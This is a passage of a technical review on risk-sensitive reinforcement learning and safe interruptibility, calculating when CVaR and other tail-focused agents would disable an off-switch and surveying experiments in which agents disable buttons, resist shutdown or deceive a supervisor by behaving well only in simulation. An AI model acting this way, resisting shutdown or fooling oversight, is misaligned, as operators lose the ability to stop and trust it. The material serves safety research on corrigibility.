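Chow and colleagues based an algorithm on the adversary. The state includes a remaining risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a remaining target, and this level changes as the adversary uses up its budget. This is convenient because the range is bounded and a single calculation covers every α. They stated that the result is optimal, and other researchers adopted the method.

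Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can be suboptimal, however finely one divides the risk levels. The CVaR of a policy is its value after the adversary has responded to it, so the agent has to commit to a policy first. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose its actions after the adversary has divided its budget between the states, which can make the computed value too high.

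A constructed example about an off-switch, not taken from Hau and colleagues, can illustrate the error. Let α = 0.5. On half of all shifts the operator is away and the return is 2. On the other half the operator stands by the button, and the robot can either block the button for a guaranteed return of 1 or leave it alone for a return of 4 or 0 with equal probability.

- If the robot blocks the button, the worst half of shifts all return 1, so CVaR is 1.
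- If it leaves the button alone, the worst half consists equally of shifts that return 0 and shifts that return 2, so CVaR is again 1.
- Choosing at random between the two also gives 1.

The algorithm nevertheless computes 4/3. If the adversary puts all its weight on the shifts with the operator present, the algorithm assumes the robot leaves the button alone, for a value of 2. If the adversary divides its weight equally, the algorithm assumes the robot blocks the button, for a value of 1.5. The adversary does best by putting two thirds of its weight on the shifts with the operator present, which gives 4/3. No real policy achieves this value, because a robot cannot adapt to how an imaginary adversary divides its weight.

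Hau and colleagues find that the method correctly evaluates a fixed policy and fails only when it is used to find the best policy. A similar method works for VaR, and algorithms with a running target are unaffected. The planner by Rigter and colleagues is one of the planners that rely on the flawed step. Such planners are therefore unsuitable for testing whether CVaR makes an agent disable its off-switch, since the agent's choice could come from the algorithm rather than the objective.

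### Nested objectives and overrides

A nested objective with an update in the style of Q-learning has the form

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ρ[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where T turns one table of Q-values into the next and ρ is a risk measure applied to the random next state s′. The probability of an override does not appear, for the same reason as in the equation for Bellman optimality that Langlois and Everitt analyse.

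The equation must also have a single solution that repeated updates approach. Two properties that Hau and colleagues include in their definition of a risk measure are enough to prove this. The measure must be *monotone*, meaning that better outcomes never lower its value, and *cash-invariant*, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to its value. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d:

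1. In each state, the highest entries of the two tables also differ by at most d.
2. The next value under the first table is therefore never more than d above the next value under the second. Because ρ is monotone and cash-invariant, the same is true after applying ρ. The argument also works with the tables swapped.
3. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd.

Each update thus shrinks the difference by a factor of at least γ, so all starting tables lead to the same solution, which is the optimal nested value for the task without overrides. CVaR, VaR and the entropic measure all have both properties. A nested learner of this kind therefore ignores overrides at every α, even as α approaches zero, if it explores enough and estimates ρ correctly. In the two-state example, where overrides occur only in s₂, moving to s₂ is worth 2 and staying away is worth 1.9 at every α, because each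 action has only one possible next state and ρ has no spread to act on.

An on-policy version that applies ρ to the value of the next *executed* action behaves very differently. If an override is the worse of two outcomes, CVaR raises its probability from θ to θ/α, capped at 1. With θ = 0.1, the average target for moving to s₂ is 1.95, so a risk-neutral Sarsa learner still moves there. At α = 0.1, the tail-focused learner treats the override as certain, so its target is 1.5 and it avoids s₂.

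The entropic measure is a static objective that behaves like a nested one. *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) uses a Bellman equation for the entropic value of the whole discounted return. The risk aversion is multiplied by the discount factor γ at each step, so the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. The equation takes a maximum over actions and has no term for overrides, so a learner that solves it also ignores them.

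Less is known about the fixed approach, which is common in distributional reinforcement learning, where the agent estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of just the mean. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, point out that the updates are known to converge if the agent picks actions by their mean return, but not if it picks them by their CVaR. This update has no override term either, but without a convergence guarantee we can't conclude what the agent ends up doing.

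*The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for a fixed policy. An agent can learn that policy's return distribution from data generated by another policy, provided the other policy gives some probability to every action the first might take. An override that always succeeds violates this condition, which is one more reason to keep θ below 1 during learning.

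### Learning from whole episodes

Many policy-gradient methods do not bootstrap. They run complete episodes and then adjust the policy so that good episodes become more likely. Wang, Kallus and Sun credit Tamar and coworkers with a method of this kind for static CVaR, which converges to a local optimum. The gradient follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with b set to the VaR:

∇CVaR_α = −(1/α) E[ (b − G)⁺ ∇ log P(episode) ]

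Each episode has a weight equal to its shortfall, and episodes that reach the target have no weight at all.

The operator stopped one of the ten listed shifts, which returned 2. A risk-neutral method that compares each shift with the mean of 36 gives the stopped shift 40% of the total absolute weight. With CVaR at α = 0.5, its share is 38/56, or 68%. At α = 0.2, the target is 30 and only the stopped shift falls below it, so that shift provides the whole learning signal.

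The method uses only the recorded return, so it responds the same way whether the operator ended the shift or overrode the robot's actions for most of it. In both cases the gradient makes the robot's behaviour on that shift less likely, including anything that prompted the operator to step in. Leaving the overridden steps out of the calculation does not solve this, because the steps before them are still weighted by the low return. If the robot cannot influence the chance of an interruption or how much return it loses to one, these effects cancel out over many shifts and only add noise. If it can, static CVaR gives it both of the incentives that Langlois and Everitt found for reward maximisation: to steer away from overrides and to shape its policy to avoid triggering them.

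A possible remedy is to estimate the missing part of an interrupted return, as is done for time limits. A mean would be unsuitable because it would replace an uncertain outcome with a certain one and hide part of the tail. The training code would have to sample the rest of the return from a learned distribution for uninterrupted shifts. The method of Tang and colleagues could in principle supply such a distribution, but using it would give up the simplicity that makes whole-episode methods attractive.

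### After a costly interruption

The equation for the running target takes a minimum over actions and has no override term. In the discounted case, Bäuerle and Ott prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution. For a given starting target, the learned values therefore do not depend on future overrides. Past overrides still matter because they reduce the reward the agent has collected, which leaves more of the target to collect.

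Suppose the robot's target is 40 boxes. Late in the shift it can choose between a task that yields 8 boxes for certain and one that yields 12 with probability 0.75 and none otherwise, for a mean of 9. On a normal shift it has already shelved 32 boxes and needs 8 more. The certain task leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 0.25 × 8 = 2, so it takes the certain task. If overrides have reduced its total by 12 boxes, it has shelved 20 and needs 20 more. The certain task now leaves a shortfall of 12 and the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 20 − 9 = 11, so it takes the gamble.

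After the interruption, not even 12 boxes would reach the target. The expected shortfall is therefore the remaining target minus the mean number of boxes, so minimising it is the same as maximising the mean, and the robot is risk-neutral for the rest of the shift. Suppose the gamble's bad outcome is that the operator ends the shift. The robot then avoids the risk of a stop on normal shifts but accepts that risk on shifts when it has already lost a lot of time to overrides.

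Gagne and Dayan observe the same change in their precommitted agent, whose α rises from 0.1 to 1 when it unluckily lands in state B. They also test an agent on a grid with a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, a loss of 2 for quitting and a loss of 15 for falling into lava. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal even from the row beside the lava, although an agent starting there with the same α would quit. They use Chow and colleagues' method, so the policy may not be exactly optimal, but the exact theory predicts the same kind of change.

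The robot may also reach its target early. If rewards are never negative, its shortfall is then zero whatever it does. It no longer has a reason to prevent a stop, but it also has none to leave the button alone or keep working, so its behavior depends on how the program breaks ties.

Overrides can also affect the starting target if the learner sets it to a quantile of its recorded returns. Frequent interruptions then lower the target, which can change the robot's behaviour even on shifts when nobody interrupts it. Overrides have no influence on the target if the learner instead computes it from its values for the uninterrupted task.

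### Stops that are part of the dynamics

When a stop is a transition to a terminal or frozen state, that state is one of the possible values of s′ in every equation above, so all of the methods account for it. Suppose the next step ends the episode with probability p, and continuing is worth D more than stopping. The possibility of a stop then lowers the value of the current action, before discounting, by pD for a risk-neutral learner and by min(1, p/α) × D for a nested CVaR learner. Static CVaR also multiplies by up to 1/α, but it applies this factor to the probability of the whole interrupted episode.

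For a single possible interruption with a true probability of 2%, α = 0.1 and a low return if it happens, the learners in effect use these probabilities:

| Learner | Action override | Stop in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0% | 2% |
| Sarsa | 2% | 2% |
| Nested CVaR, best next action | 0% | 20% |
| Nested CVaR, executed next action | 20% | 20% |
| Static CVaR, running target | 0% | up to 20% |
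| Static CVaR, whole episodes | up to 20% | up to 20% |

The larger numbers hold only if the stopped episodes are among the worst. If the operator stops the robot only after it has shelved 42 boxes, and the VaR is 40, static CVaR gives the stop no weight. A tail-focused robot then has less incentive to prevent the stop than a risk-neutral one, which would still gain from shelving a few more boxes.

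### A risk-sensitive definition of safe interruptibility

The only change Orseau and Armstrong's definition needs for a nested objective is to replace the expected values of the agent's policy and the best policy with their nested values.

For static CVaR, comparing the CVaR of the remaining return under the two policies would be a mistake, because an agent with the optimal plan can fail this test even if nobody has ever interrupted it. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the optimal plan goes left in state B. Measured from B at α = 0.1, this has a CVaR of −2, although 0 is available, so the gap is 2 whenever the agent arrives in B.

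The comparison should instead use the remaining target. Let L^π(h, b) be the expected shortfall if the agent has history h and remaining target b, follows π, and nobody interrupts it again. The learner is safely interruptible for static CVaR if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θ approaching 1 for which

L^π(h, b) − min_π′ L^π′(h, b) → 0

and the starting target approaches one that is optimal for the uninterrupted task. This fits Bäuerle and Ott's observation that decisions become consistent over time if one fixes the target rather than α.

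The limit also has to be taken over many episodes, with the target reset each time, rather than over one endless life. In a discounted life, the agent divides the remaining target by γ at every step, while the return it can still earn stays bounded. Eventually the target is almost always out of reach or already met, and the agent is then risk-neutral or indifferent. Bäuerle and colleagues prove something similar for the entropic measure. With γ = 0.9, risk aversion after 50 steps is about 0.5% of its initial level, and from some point on the agent can follow a policy that is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent. Testing only the distant future of such a life would therefore not show how risk aversion affects the response to interruption.

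### What a proof would still need

The argument for nested objectives describes the solution of an equation. A proof would also have to show that a learner finds this solution from samples, which is harder than for Q-learning. Q-learning uses one sampled next state per update, and its errors average out. The CVaR of a single sample is just that sample, so averaging these updates would give the mean. To learn the CVaR, the learner needs a separate estimate of the tail for each state and action.

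Tail estimates also require more data. Wang, Kallus and Sun prove that, for any algorithm, there are problems in which the total loss during learning is at least proportional to 1/√α. Reaching a given average loss per episode can therefore take ten times as many episodes at α = 0.1 as for a risk-neutral learner.

Interruptions make this worse, because θ has to approach 1. Under Orseau and Armstrong's visit-based schedule, the guaranteed probability that the agent explores without interruption on its n-th visit to a state is at most 1/n. To expect one result from the worst tenth, a learner needs ten such trials, which the schedule guarantees only after about 12,000 visits. For the worst twentieth, it needs twenty trials and about 270 million visits. The trials never stop, so convergence in the limit remains possible, but a guarantee that takes this long has little practical value.

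The closest result to what is needed concerns a different objective. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study a Q-learner that never resets and minimises the average cost of its worst individual time steps. They prove that its estimates track their changing targets as exploration decreases, even if some actions account for a vanishing share of the updates, as happens when an operator overrides those actions more and more reliably. An earlier algorithm by Rojas and Lee needed balanced updates. The new guarantee for the policy itself is only local. It applies if the policy comes close enough to a suitable solution late enough in training.

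Long-run objectives may suit robots that work without episodes. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that static and nested measures are both incompatible with endless learning. A static measure needs unlimited memory if its horizon is infinite, and leaves out everything after the horizon if it is finite. They object to nested measures because time consistency prevents new observations from changing how risky an outcome looks. This argument is less convincing than the first, because a learner could apply a time-consistent measure to a model that it keeps revising. They propose a class of *ergodic* measures instead, which assess risk over the long run.

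Wang, Cao and colleagues note that long-run CVaR does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them, so one stop of a hundred steps counts the same as a hundred separate one-step pauses. Overrides also affect the Q-values, even though the paper's update uses the best next action. The learner estimates the tail threshold from the costs it actually incurs, including those during overrides, and this threshold enters every Q-value.

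Suppose that α = 0.1, overrides keep a robot idle for 15% of its steps, and an idle step has a higher cost than any working step. The worst 10% of steps are then all idle, so the threshold rises to the cost of an idle step. No working step has a cost above that threshold, so the learner assigns the same cost to every working action and can no longer distinguish better actions from worse ones.

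## Worked calculations: when a tail-focused learner pays to avoid interruption

A learner that loses return to interruptions will still leave its off-switch alone if disabling it would reduce its return too much. A single decision is enough to calculate the threshold. At the start of a shift, a robot can leave its switch working or disable it. If the switch works, the operator stops the robot with probability p. The robot's return is G if the shift runs to the end and a lower number, L, if the operator stops it. Disabling the switch reduces the return by c but prevents the stop, so the return is G − c for certain. The stop is part of the dynamics and the training code treats it as a termination, so every learner's estimates include it. The thresholds are derived here from the definitions of the mean and CVaR, not taken from published findings.

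### The break-even probability

With the switch working, the mean return is (1 − p)G + pL, or G − p(G − L). A risk-neutral learner therefore disables the switch when

p(G − L) > c

For a CVaR learner, suppose that stops are rarer than α. The worst fraction α of shifts then contains every stopped shift, plus enough ordinary ones to make up the number:

CVaR_α = [pL + (α − p)G]/α = G − (p/α)(G − L)

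The learner disables the switch when

(p/α)(G − L) > c

If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of shifts consists entirely of stopped shifts. CVaR is then L, and the learner disables the switch when G − L > c. Increasing p further does not change this condition.

In the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, G = 42, c = 4 and L = −100, so G − L = 142. The risk-neutral learner breaks even at p = 4/142, or about 2.8%, and the learner with α = 0.1 breaks even at about 0.28%.

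The gridworld's 50% chance of a stop is far above both thresholds, so the published environment cannot show whether an agent is risk-averse. To test for that, an experimenter would have to lower the probability to between 0.28% and 2.8%.

The thresholds are sensitive to details that look minor. If the tile ended the episode on the fifth step instead of freezing the agent, L would be −5 and the thresholds would triple, to 8.5% and 0.85%. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, although the environment has no discounting. With that discount factor, the returns of 42, 38 and −100 become about 38.9, 33.4 and −63.4, and the risk-neutral threshold rises from 2.8% to 5.4%.

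The same formulas give the highest price each learner would pay to disable the switch, again with G − L = 142:

| Probability of a stop | Risk-neutral | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 14 | 142 |
| 10% | 14 | 28 | 142 | 142 |
| 50% | 71 | 142 | 142 | 142 |

Attitude to risk matters most for switches that operators rarely use. At a 1% chance of a stop, the learner with α = 0.01 would give up a hundred times as much reward to avoid interruption as the risk-neutral learner would, but at a 50% chance it would give up only twice as much.

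However, a very rare stop may never occur in training. CVaR multiplies the probabilities of bad events, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that this affects only events with nonzero probability. Suppose the operator stops one shift in 200. The learner with α = 0.1 should give up as much as 7.1 points to disable the switch. But there is a 37% chance that 200 training shifts contain no stop at all, and a learner that estimates p as zero will give up nothing, however small its α.

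### Where caution protects the switch

So far, the tail-focused learner has always been at least as willing as the risk-neutral one to disable the switch. This result depends on the assumptions that being stopped is the worst possible outcome and that trying to prevent it is safe, either of which may be false.

Suppose that 10% of shifts end in a motor fire with a return of −200, whether or not the switch works, and that the operator stops the robot on another 30%. Preventing the stops gains a risk-neutral learner 0.3 × 142 = 42.6 points on average, so it gives up 4 points to disable the switch. For the learner with α = 0.1, the fires already fill the tail. Its score is −200 with the switch working and −204 with the switch disabled, assuming it loses the 4 points on those shifts too, so it leaves the switch alone. If fires happen on only 9% of shifts, though, stops make up the remaining tenth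 of the tail, and the learner will give up as many as 14.2 points to prevent them.

The attempt to disable the switch can also go wrong. Suppose the chance of a stop is 5%, and 1% of attempts damage the robot so badly that it returns −200. The mean return is 34.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 0.99 × 38 − 2 = 35.6 if it tries to disable it, so a risk-neutral learner slightly prefers the attempt. As α falls, this preference first strengthens and then reverses. At α = 0.1, leaving the switch alone gives −29 and the attempt gives 14.2, a much larger advantage than in the risk-neutral case. At α = 0.01, the values are −100 and −200, so the learner leaves the switch alone, as does any learner with α below about 1.7%.

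A tail-focused learner may refuse to resist interruption if resisting only lowers the chance of a stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a model of this kind by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent a press. Suppose that trying to prevent a press reduces its chance from 50% to 20% and loses the agent 4 points whatever happens. The risk-neutral learner tries, because the lower chance of a stop adds 42.6 points to its expected return, more than the 4 it loses. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of stopped shifts either way, so trying only lowers the score from −100 to −104.

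In other tasks, stopping prevents losses. Suppose the rest of a shift will bring 10 points with probability 0.9 and a loss of 30 otherwise, for a mean of 6, while a stop earns the robot nothing more. If the operator presses the button half the time, a risk-neutral learner would give up as many as 3 points to disable it. For the learner with α = 0.1, continuing is worth −30 if the button is disabled and −15 if it works, because the operator halves the chance of the loss. This learner would not disable the button even if doing so took no points, and it would press the button itself if it could.

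*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) computes the best policies for a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and can quit at any time with the money in hand. A one-unit bet gains 0.36 units on average. The paper measures risk with EVaR, which is related to CVaR and built from the entropic risk measure. At α = 0.2 the best policy is to quit at once, whatever the gambler holds, and at α = 0.9 it is to make larger bets. Attitude to risk can therefore determine whether a learner seeks or avoids the end of an episode when both gains and losses are still possible.

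### Discounting and random termination

Programmers often leave stops out of the simulation and rely on the discount factor to represent them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) justify this in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* by noting that if every step has the same probability 1 − γ of being the last, the expected total reward equals the expected discounted reward. Their examples of such termination include someone shutting down a robot.

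The equality holds for the mean and fails for the tail. Let a robot earn 1 point per step, with γ = 0.9. Under discounting its return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

for certain, so CVaR is 10 at every α. Now drop the discounting and let the operator end the shift after each step with probability 0.1. The average shift lasts ten steps, so the mean return is again 10. But one shift in ten ends after a single step. These shifts are the worst tenth, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. At α = 0.5 it is about 3.4. A designer who swaps one model for the other changes nothing for a risk-neutral learner, while the tail-focused learner's score falls by 90%.

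Su and colleagues make the same point with the entropic measure and a reward of −0.2 per step, which gives a mean return of −2 under both discounting and random termination. The risk-adjusted value of the discounted return stays at −2 however risk-averse the learner is, but under random termination it falls as risk aversion grows. By the entropic formula, it is about −6.1 at β = 0.5 and minus infinity once β exceeds 0.53. The bad tail is the long episodes, because every step has a negative reward. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is an inappropriate model of random termination for risk-averse objectives.

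Nested CVaR keeps a simple link between the two. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, study a single reward at the end of a chain of steps, each of which ends the episode with probability 5%. For a nested learner this works exactly like discounting, but with a lower factor:

γ′ = 1 − (1 − γ)/α

At α = 0.1, the 5% hazard counts as 50%. A reward of 1 that lies three steps away is worth 0.86 to a risk-neutral learner and 0.125 to the nested one. It is worth nothing to a static learner with the same α, because more than a tenth of episodes end before the reward arrives. With a milder α of 0.3, Gagne and Dayan show that the static learner's remaining α falls to 0.26 after it survives one step and 0.22 after two, so the next 5% hazard counts as 17% at the start and 23% two steps later. A static learner would therefore give up more reward to remove the same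 risk of interruption after surviving several steps than at the start.

The choice between the two models can also reverse a plan. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat a discount function as the probability of surviving to a given time. If the hazard is constant but unknown, each uneventful step is evidence that it is low, and the survival curve can become hyperbolic, for example 1/(1 + t). Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use this curve to discount rewards in a grid with six possible targets. The nearest target gives a reward of 40 or 0, and the farthest gives 40 or 30, each with equal probability. Their most risk-averse agent, with an entropic β of 1.5, heads for the farthest target, which has a value of 2.8.

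If the curve instead describes real stops, the agent reaches the farthest target only one time in twelve and otherwise gets nothing, so the entropic value of that plan drops to about 0.06. The nearest target, which the agent reaches half the time, becomes the best of the six, with a value of 0.19. The curve and the agent's attitude to risk are the same as before, but waiting longer now makes it more likely that the operator will stop the agent.

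Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions, as it does with an off-switch that the robot can disable. A learner that uses γ to represent the switch has no incentive to disable it, but only because its model leaves out the switch and no action can change γ. If the training data also contain real stops, the learner counts the hazard twice. In the example with 1 point per step, this lowers its estimate of the mean from 10 to about 5.3.

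### Compensation for being stopped

Instead of hiding the switch, a designer can try to make the stop cost nothing. This is the idea of *utility indifference*, one of the methods that Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse. When a human asks the agent to shut down, the agent receives a compensatory reward:

payment = E[normal return, given no request] − E[shutdown return, given a request]

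With this payment, an agent that has not yet received a shutdown request pursues its normal objective as though none could arrive. In the gridworld, the payment would be 42 − (−100) = 142. A stopped episode and a finished one would both return 42, so no learner would have a reason to spend 4 points on the button.

This works at every α only because the uninterrupted return is certain. Suppose instead that the return is 60 or 24 with equal probability, which leaves the mean at 42. The formula still gives a compensating reward of 142, and the risk-neutral learner is still indifferent. But the learner with α = 0.1 values an uninterrupted shift at 24 and a stopped one at 42. It would give up to 18 points to be stopped, so the compensating reward removes its incentive to block the button but creates an incentive to press it.

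The compensating reward therefore has to raise the stopped return to 24, the risk-adjusted value of continuing, rather than to the mean. That takes 124 points instead of 142. The designer has to know the learner's α and estimate the tail of a return that the stopped robot never collected, which is harder than estimating a mean.

For static CVaR even this correction can fail when the stop is uncertain. Take α = 0.8. An uninterrupted shift is then worth

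(0.5 × 24 + 0.3 × 60)/0.8 = 37.5

and a payment that brings stopped shifts up to 37.5 makes a certain stop exactly as good as no stop. But if the operator presses the button half the time, the return is 24 or 60 on a quarter of shifts each and 37.5 on the other half. The CVaR of this mixture is only 34.7. The learner would rather be sure either way, so it has a reason to press the button or to disable it, and would pay up to 2.8 points to do so.

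The entropic measure does not have this problem, because mixing two prospects of equal entropic value gives a third with the same value. A nested objective also avoids it if the compensation equals the nested value of continuing at the moment of the stop. The stopped and continuing states then have equal value, so the risk measure has no spread to act on. Compensation is therefore more promising for nested and entropic learners than for static CVaR learners.

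Carey and Everitt also discuss *causal indifference*, which needs no compensating reward. The agent maximises the sum of two expectations, one for a world where the designer imagines setting the request to "continue" and one for a world where the designer imagines setting it to "shut down". The agent's influence on the probability of a request does not enter the sum. This would remain true if the designer replaced each expectation with a CVaR, so the method looks easier to adapt to a tail-focused learner. The designer would have to calculate a separate CVaR for each world, because a single CVaR over their mixture would depend on that probability again.

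Neither utility indifference nor causal indifference covers everything that operators want, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Carey and Everitt note that an agent under utility indifference does not prepare for a possible shutdown and may build other agents that ignore shutdown requests. Causal indifference removes that flaw but gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

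### What shutdown arguments have to assume

Calculations of this kind often support a larger argument that people could not simply turn off a dangerous AI system, because it would resist. Thorstad challenges the claim that it is difficult to design competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He does not deny that agents can resist shutdown, but he argues that existing arguments support the stronger claim only with substantial extra assumptions, which their proponents have not yet defended.

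A familiar argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and that some, such as respect for human preferences, can count against self-preservation. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. This reply doesn't apply to the disable-or-accept calculation, where the robot's only goal is its return and tampering with the switch affects that return only through the cost c. A reliably applied penalty of more than 142 points for tampering would stop every learner in the table from disabling the switch.

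Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a formal argument about situations that an agent did not meet in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces optimal behaviour on the training states. For a sufficiently patient agent, any reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation has counterparts that favour staying on, and shutdown becomes less and less likely as the agent has more places it can keep returning to. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained systems do generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. The disable-or-accept calculation avoids this assumption by covering only a learner that already knows p, G, L and c, so it cannot predict what a robot will do if it first meets an off-switch after training.

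Thornley proves, from six assumptions, that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the prospect in which the button stays unpressed. Thorstad does not challenge most of the six, but static CVaR violates two of them. The first is that shifting probability towards a prospect that is at least as good never makes a gamble worse. The second is that shifting probability between equally good prospects changes nothing. In the example with α = 0.8, a certain 37.5 and the gamble between 60 and 24 are equally good, yet an even mixture of them is worth 34.7. The theorem therefore does not cover static CVaR learners, and its conclusion can fail for them. For example, when prevention lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 20% without reducing reward, the learner with α = 0.1 still gains nothing from it. The entropic measure satisfies both assumptions.

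Thorstad also objects to a remedy from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's work by training agents to have no preference between episodes of different lengths. He argues that such agents lose performance whenever a longer episode would be useful, and that this loss can be arbitrarily large. He is right about the loss, but when the longer episode comes from disabling an operator's switch, the operator wants the agent to forgo the extra reward.

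His main objection to Thornley's argument is that a shutdown request carries information. A person who asks an agent to stop has probably noticed something, so the agent should raise its estimate of the chance that continuing would end badly. This point is much stronger for tail-focused learners. Suppose that continuing after a request leads to a disaster worth −1,000 with probability r, and otherwise returns the usual 38 for a robot with a disabled switch. Accepting the stop returns −100. The risk-neutral learner accepts it when r exceeds 138/1,038, or 13.3%. The learner with α = 0.1 accepts it when r exceeds 1.3%. Its threshold is ten times lower because of the same aversion to bad outcomes that made it ten times readier to disable the switch.

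A tail-focused learner will accept interruption to avoid a disaster only if the disaster lowers its reward. In the off-switch gridworld, the operators stop the robot to keep it from colliding with other workers in a narrow corridor. Leike and colleagues left the workers out of the environment and the collisions out of the reward, so a robot that disables the switch gets 38 points even if the interruption would have prevented a collision.

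## Experiments in which learners can disable or avoid an interruption

Several research groups have trained agents in small worlds that contain an off-switch or something like it. The results agree well with the theorems for risk-neutral learners. They also show which details of the training setup determine the outcome, most of which would matter for a tail-focused learner too.

### The off-switch gridworld

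In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents in their off-switch gridworld. A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables the interruption, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

Rainbow's result depends on which action it updates after an interruption. On the interruption tile, the agent tries to move left, towards the goal, but an interruption makes it execute "up" instead, which keeps it where it is. Leike and colleagues changed their code so that Rainbow updates its estimate for "up". The estimate for "left" then reflects only the successful attempts and leaves out the risk of interruption. If Rainbow had updated "left" after every attempt, it would have learned that the move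 fails half the time, and it would have had good reason to press the button. The action stored in the code therefore determines whether the interruption is an action override or part of the dynamics.

Rainbow learns a distribution of returns over 100 possible values but picks the action with the highest mean, so its behaviour is not evidence about risk aversion. The highest of those values was 50. If the range was symmetric, as is common, the lowest was −50, and the distribution could not represent the discounted return of about −63 from a frozen episode. This would hardly affect a comparison of means at a 50% chance of interruption, but it would cut off part of the tail that a CVaR learner uses.

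Leike and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning algorithms as insensitive to risk and suggest combining distributional learners with risk-sensitive objectives. They suggest this for a different gridworld, where a robot has to cross an island without touching the water.

### Four learners, three tasks

Langlois and Everitt repeated the off-switch test with tabular learners, one for each objective in their theory. Interrupted agents end up in a cell added next to the interruption tile, so an agent's position reveals whether it has been interrupted. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. The plots cover 15 runs per learner, although an appendix gives the number as 10.

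Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, and individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this instability to the fixed learning rate, which they chose because the usual shrinking rate was extremely slow to carry the lost reward from a permanent interruption back to earlier steps. A CVaR learner would face the same delay with fewer relevant episodes to learn from.

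In Langlois and Everitt's second task, the agent passes a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's chosen action 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which ignore overrides, drank the whisky, while the two learners that had disabled the off-switch avoided it. They point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by recording the intended action after the whisky and the executed action at the off-switch.

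Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow also drank the whisky when it updated from one reward at a time, but quickly learned to avoid the bottle when it updated from three. This is because multi-step updates include some of the agent's own later actions. Any test of interruption with a modern distributional learner should therefore use single-step updates or treat the number of steps as a variable.

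The third task, Simulation-Oversight, lets the agent deceive a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Completing the job honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. When the agent is about to act in reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a return of −3. Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The mean returns below follow from the task's rules:

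| Learner | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would get 1.8. Only the evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be the best to have, because they make the flaw obvious.

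From the same rules, we can predict how tail-focused learners would behave, though nobody appears to have tested this. If a learner maximises the CVaR of whole episodes at α = 0.5, the deceptive policy is worth 2.4 and the honest one 1.6, so it would deceive the supervisor too. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of the episodes that land in simulation by accident, so both policies score 0 and the learner has no reason to prefer either. A nested learner that uses the best next action would try to exploit the flaw in both places at every α, and the supervisor would catch it.

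### Simulated reward after a stop

Riedl and Harrison, in *Enter the Matrix*, try to keep the agent from ever seeing a loss of reward. When the operator presses the button, the agent's inputs and outputs switch from the robot's body to a simulation of the same task. The agent keeps collecting reward there while the operator moves the body to safety. After the operator releases the button, a frozen copy of the policy steers the body back to work. The learning copy stays in the simulation until the body reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

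One experiment tested this with Q-learning in a gridworld where the agent earns 10 points per step in one cell and loses 1 point per step elsewhere. Each trial lasts 1,000 steps. A simulated human presses a button about 50 times per trial. Each press moves the agent away from its cell. The agent can walk to the button and disable it.

| Condition | Total reward | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
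| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual world with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

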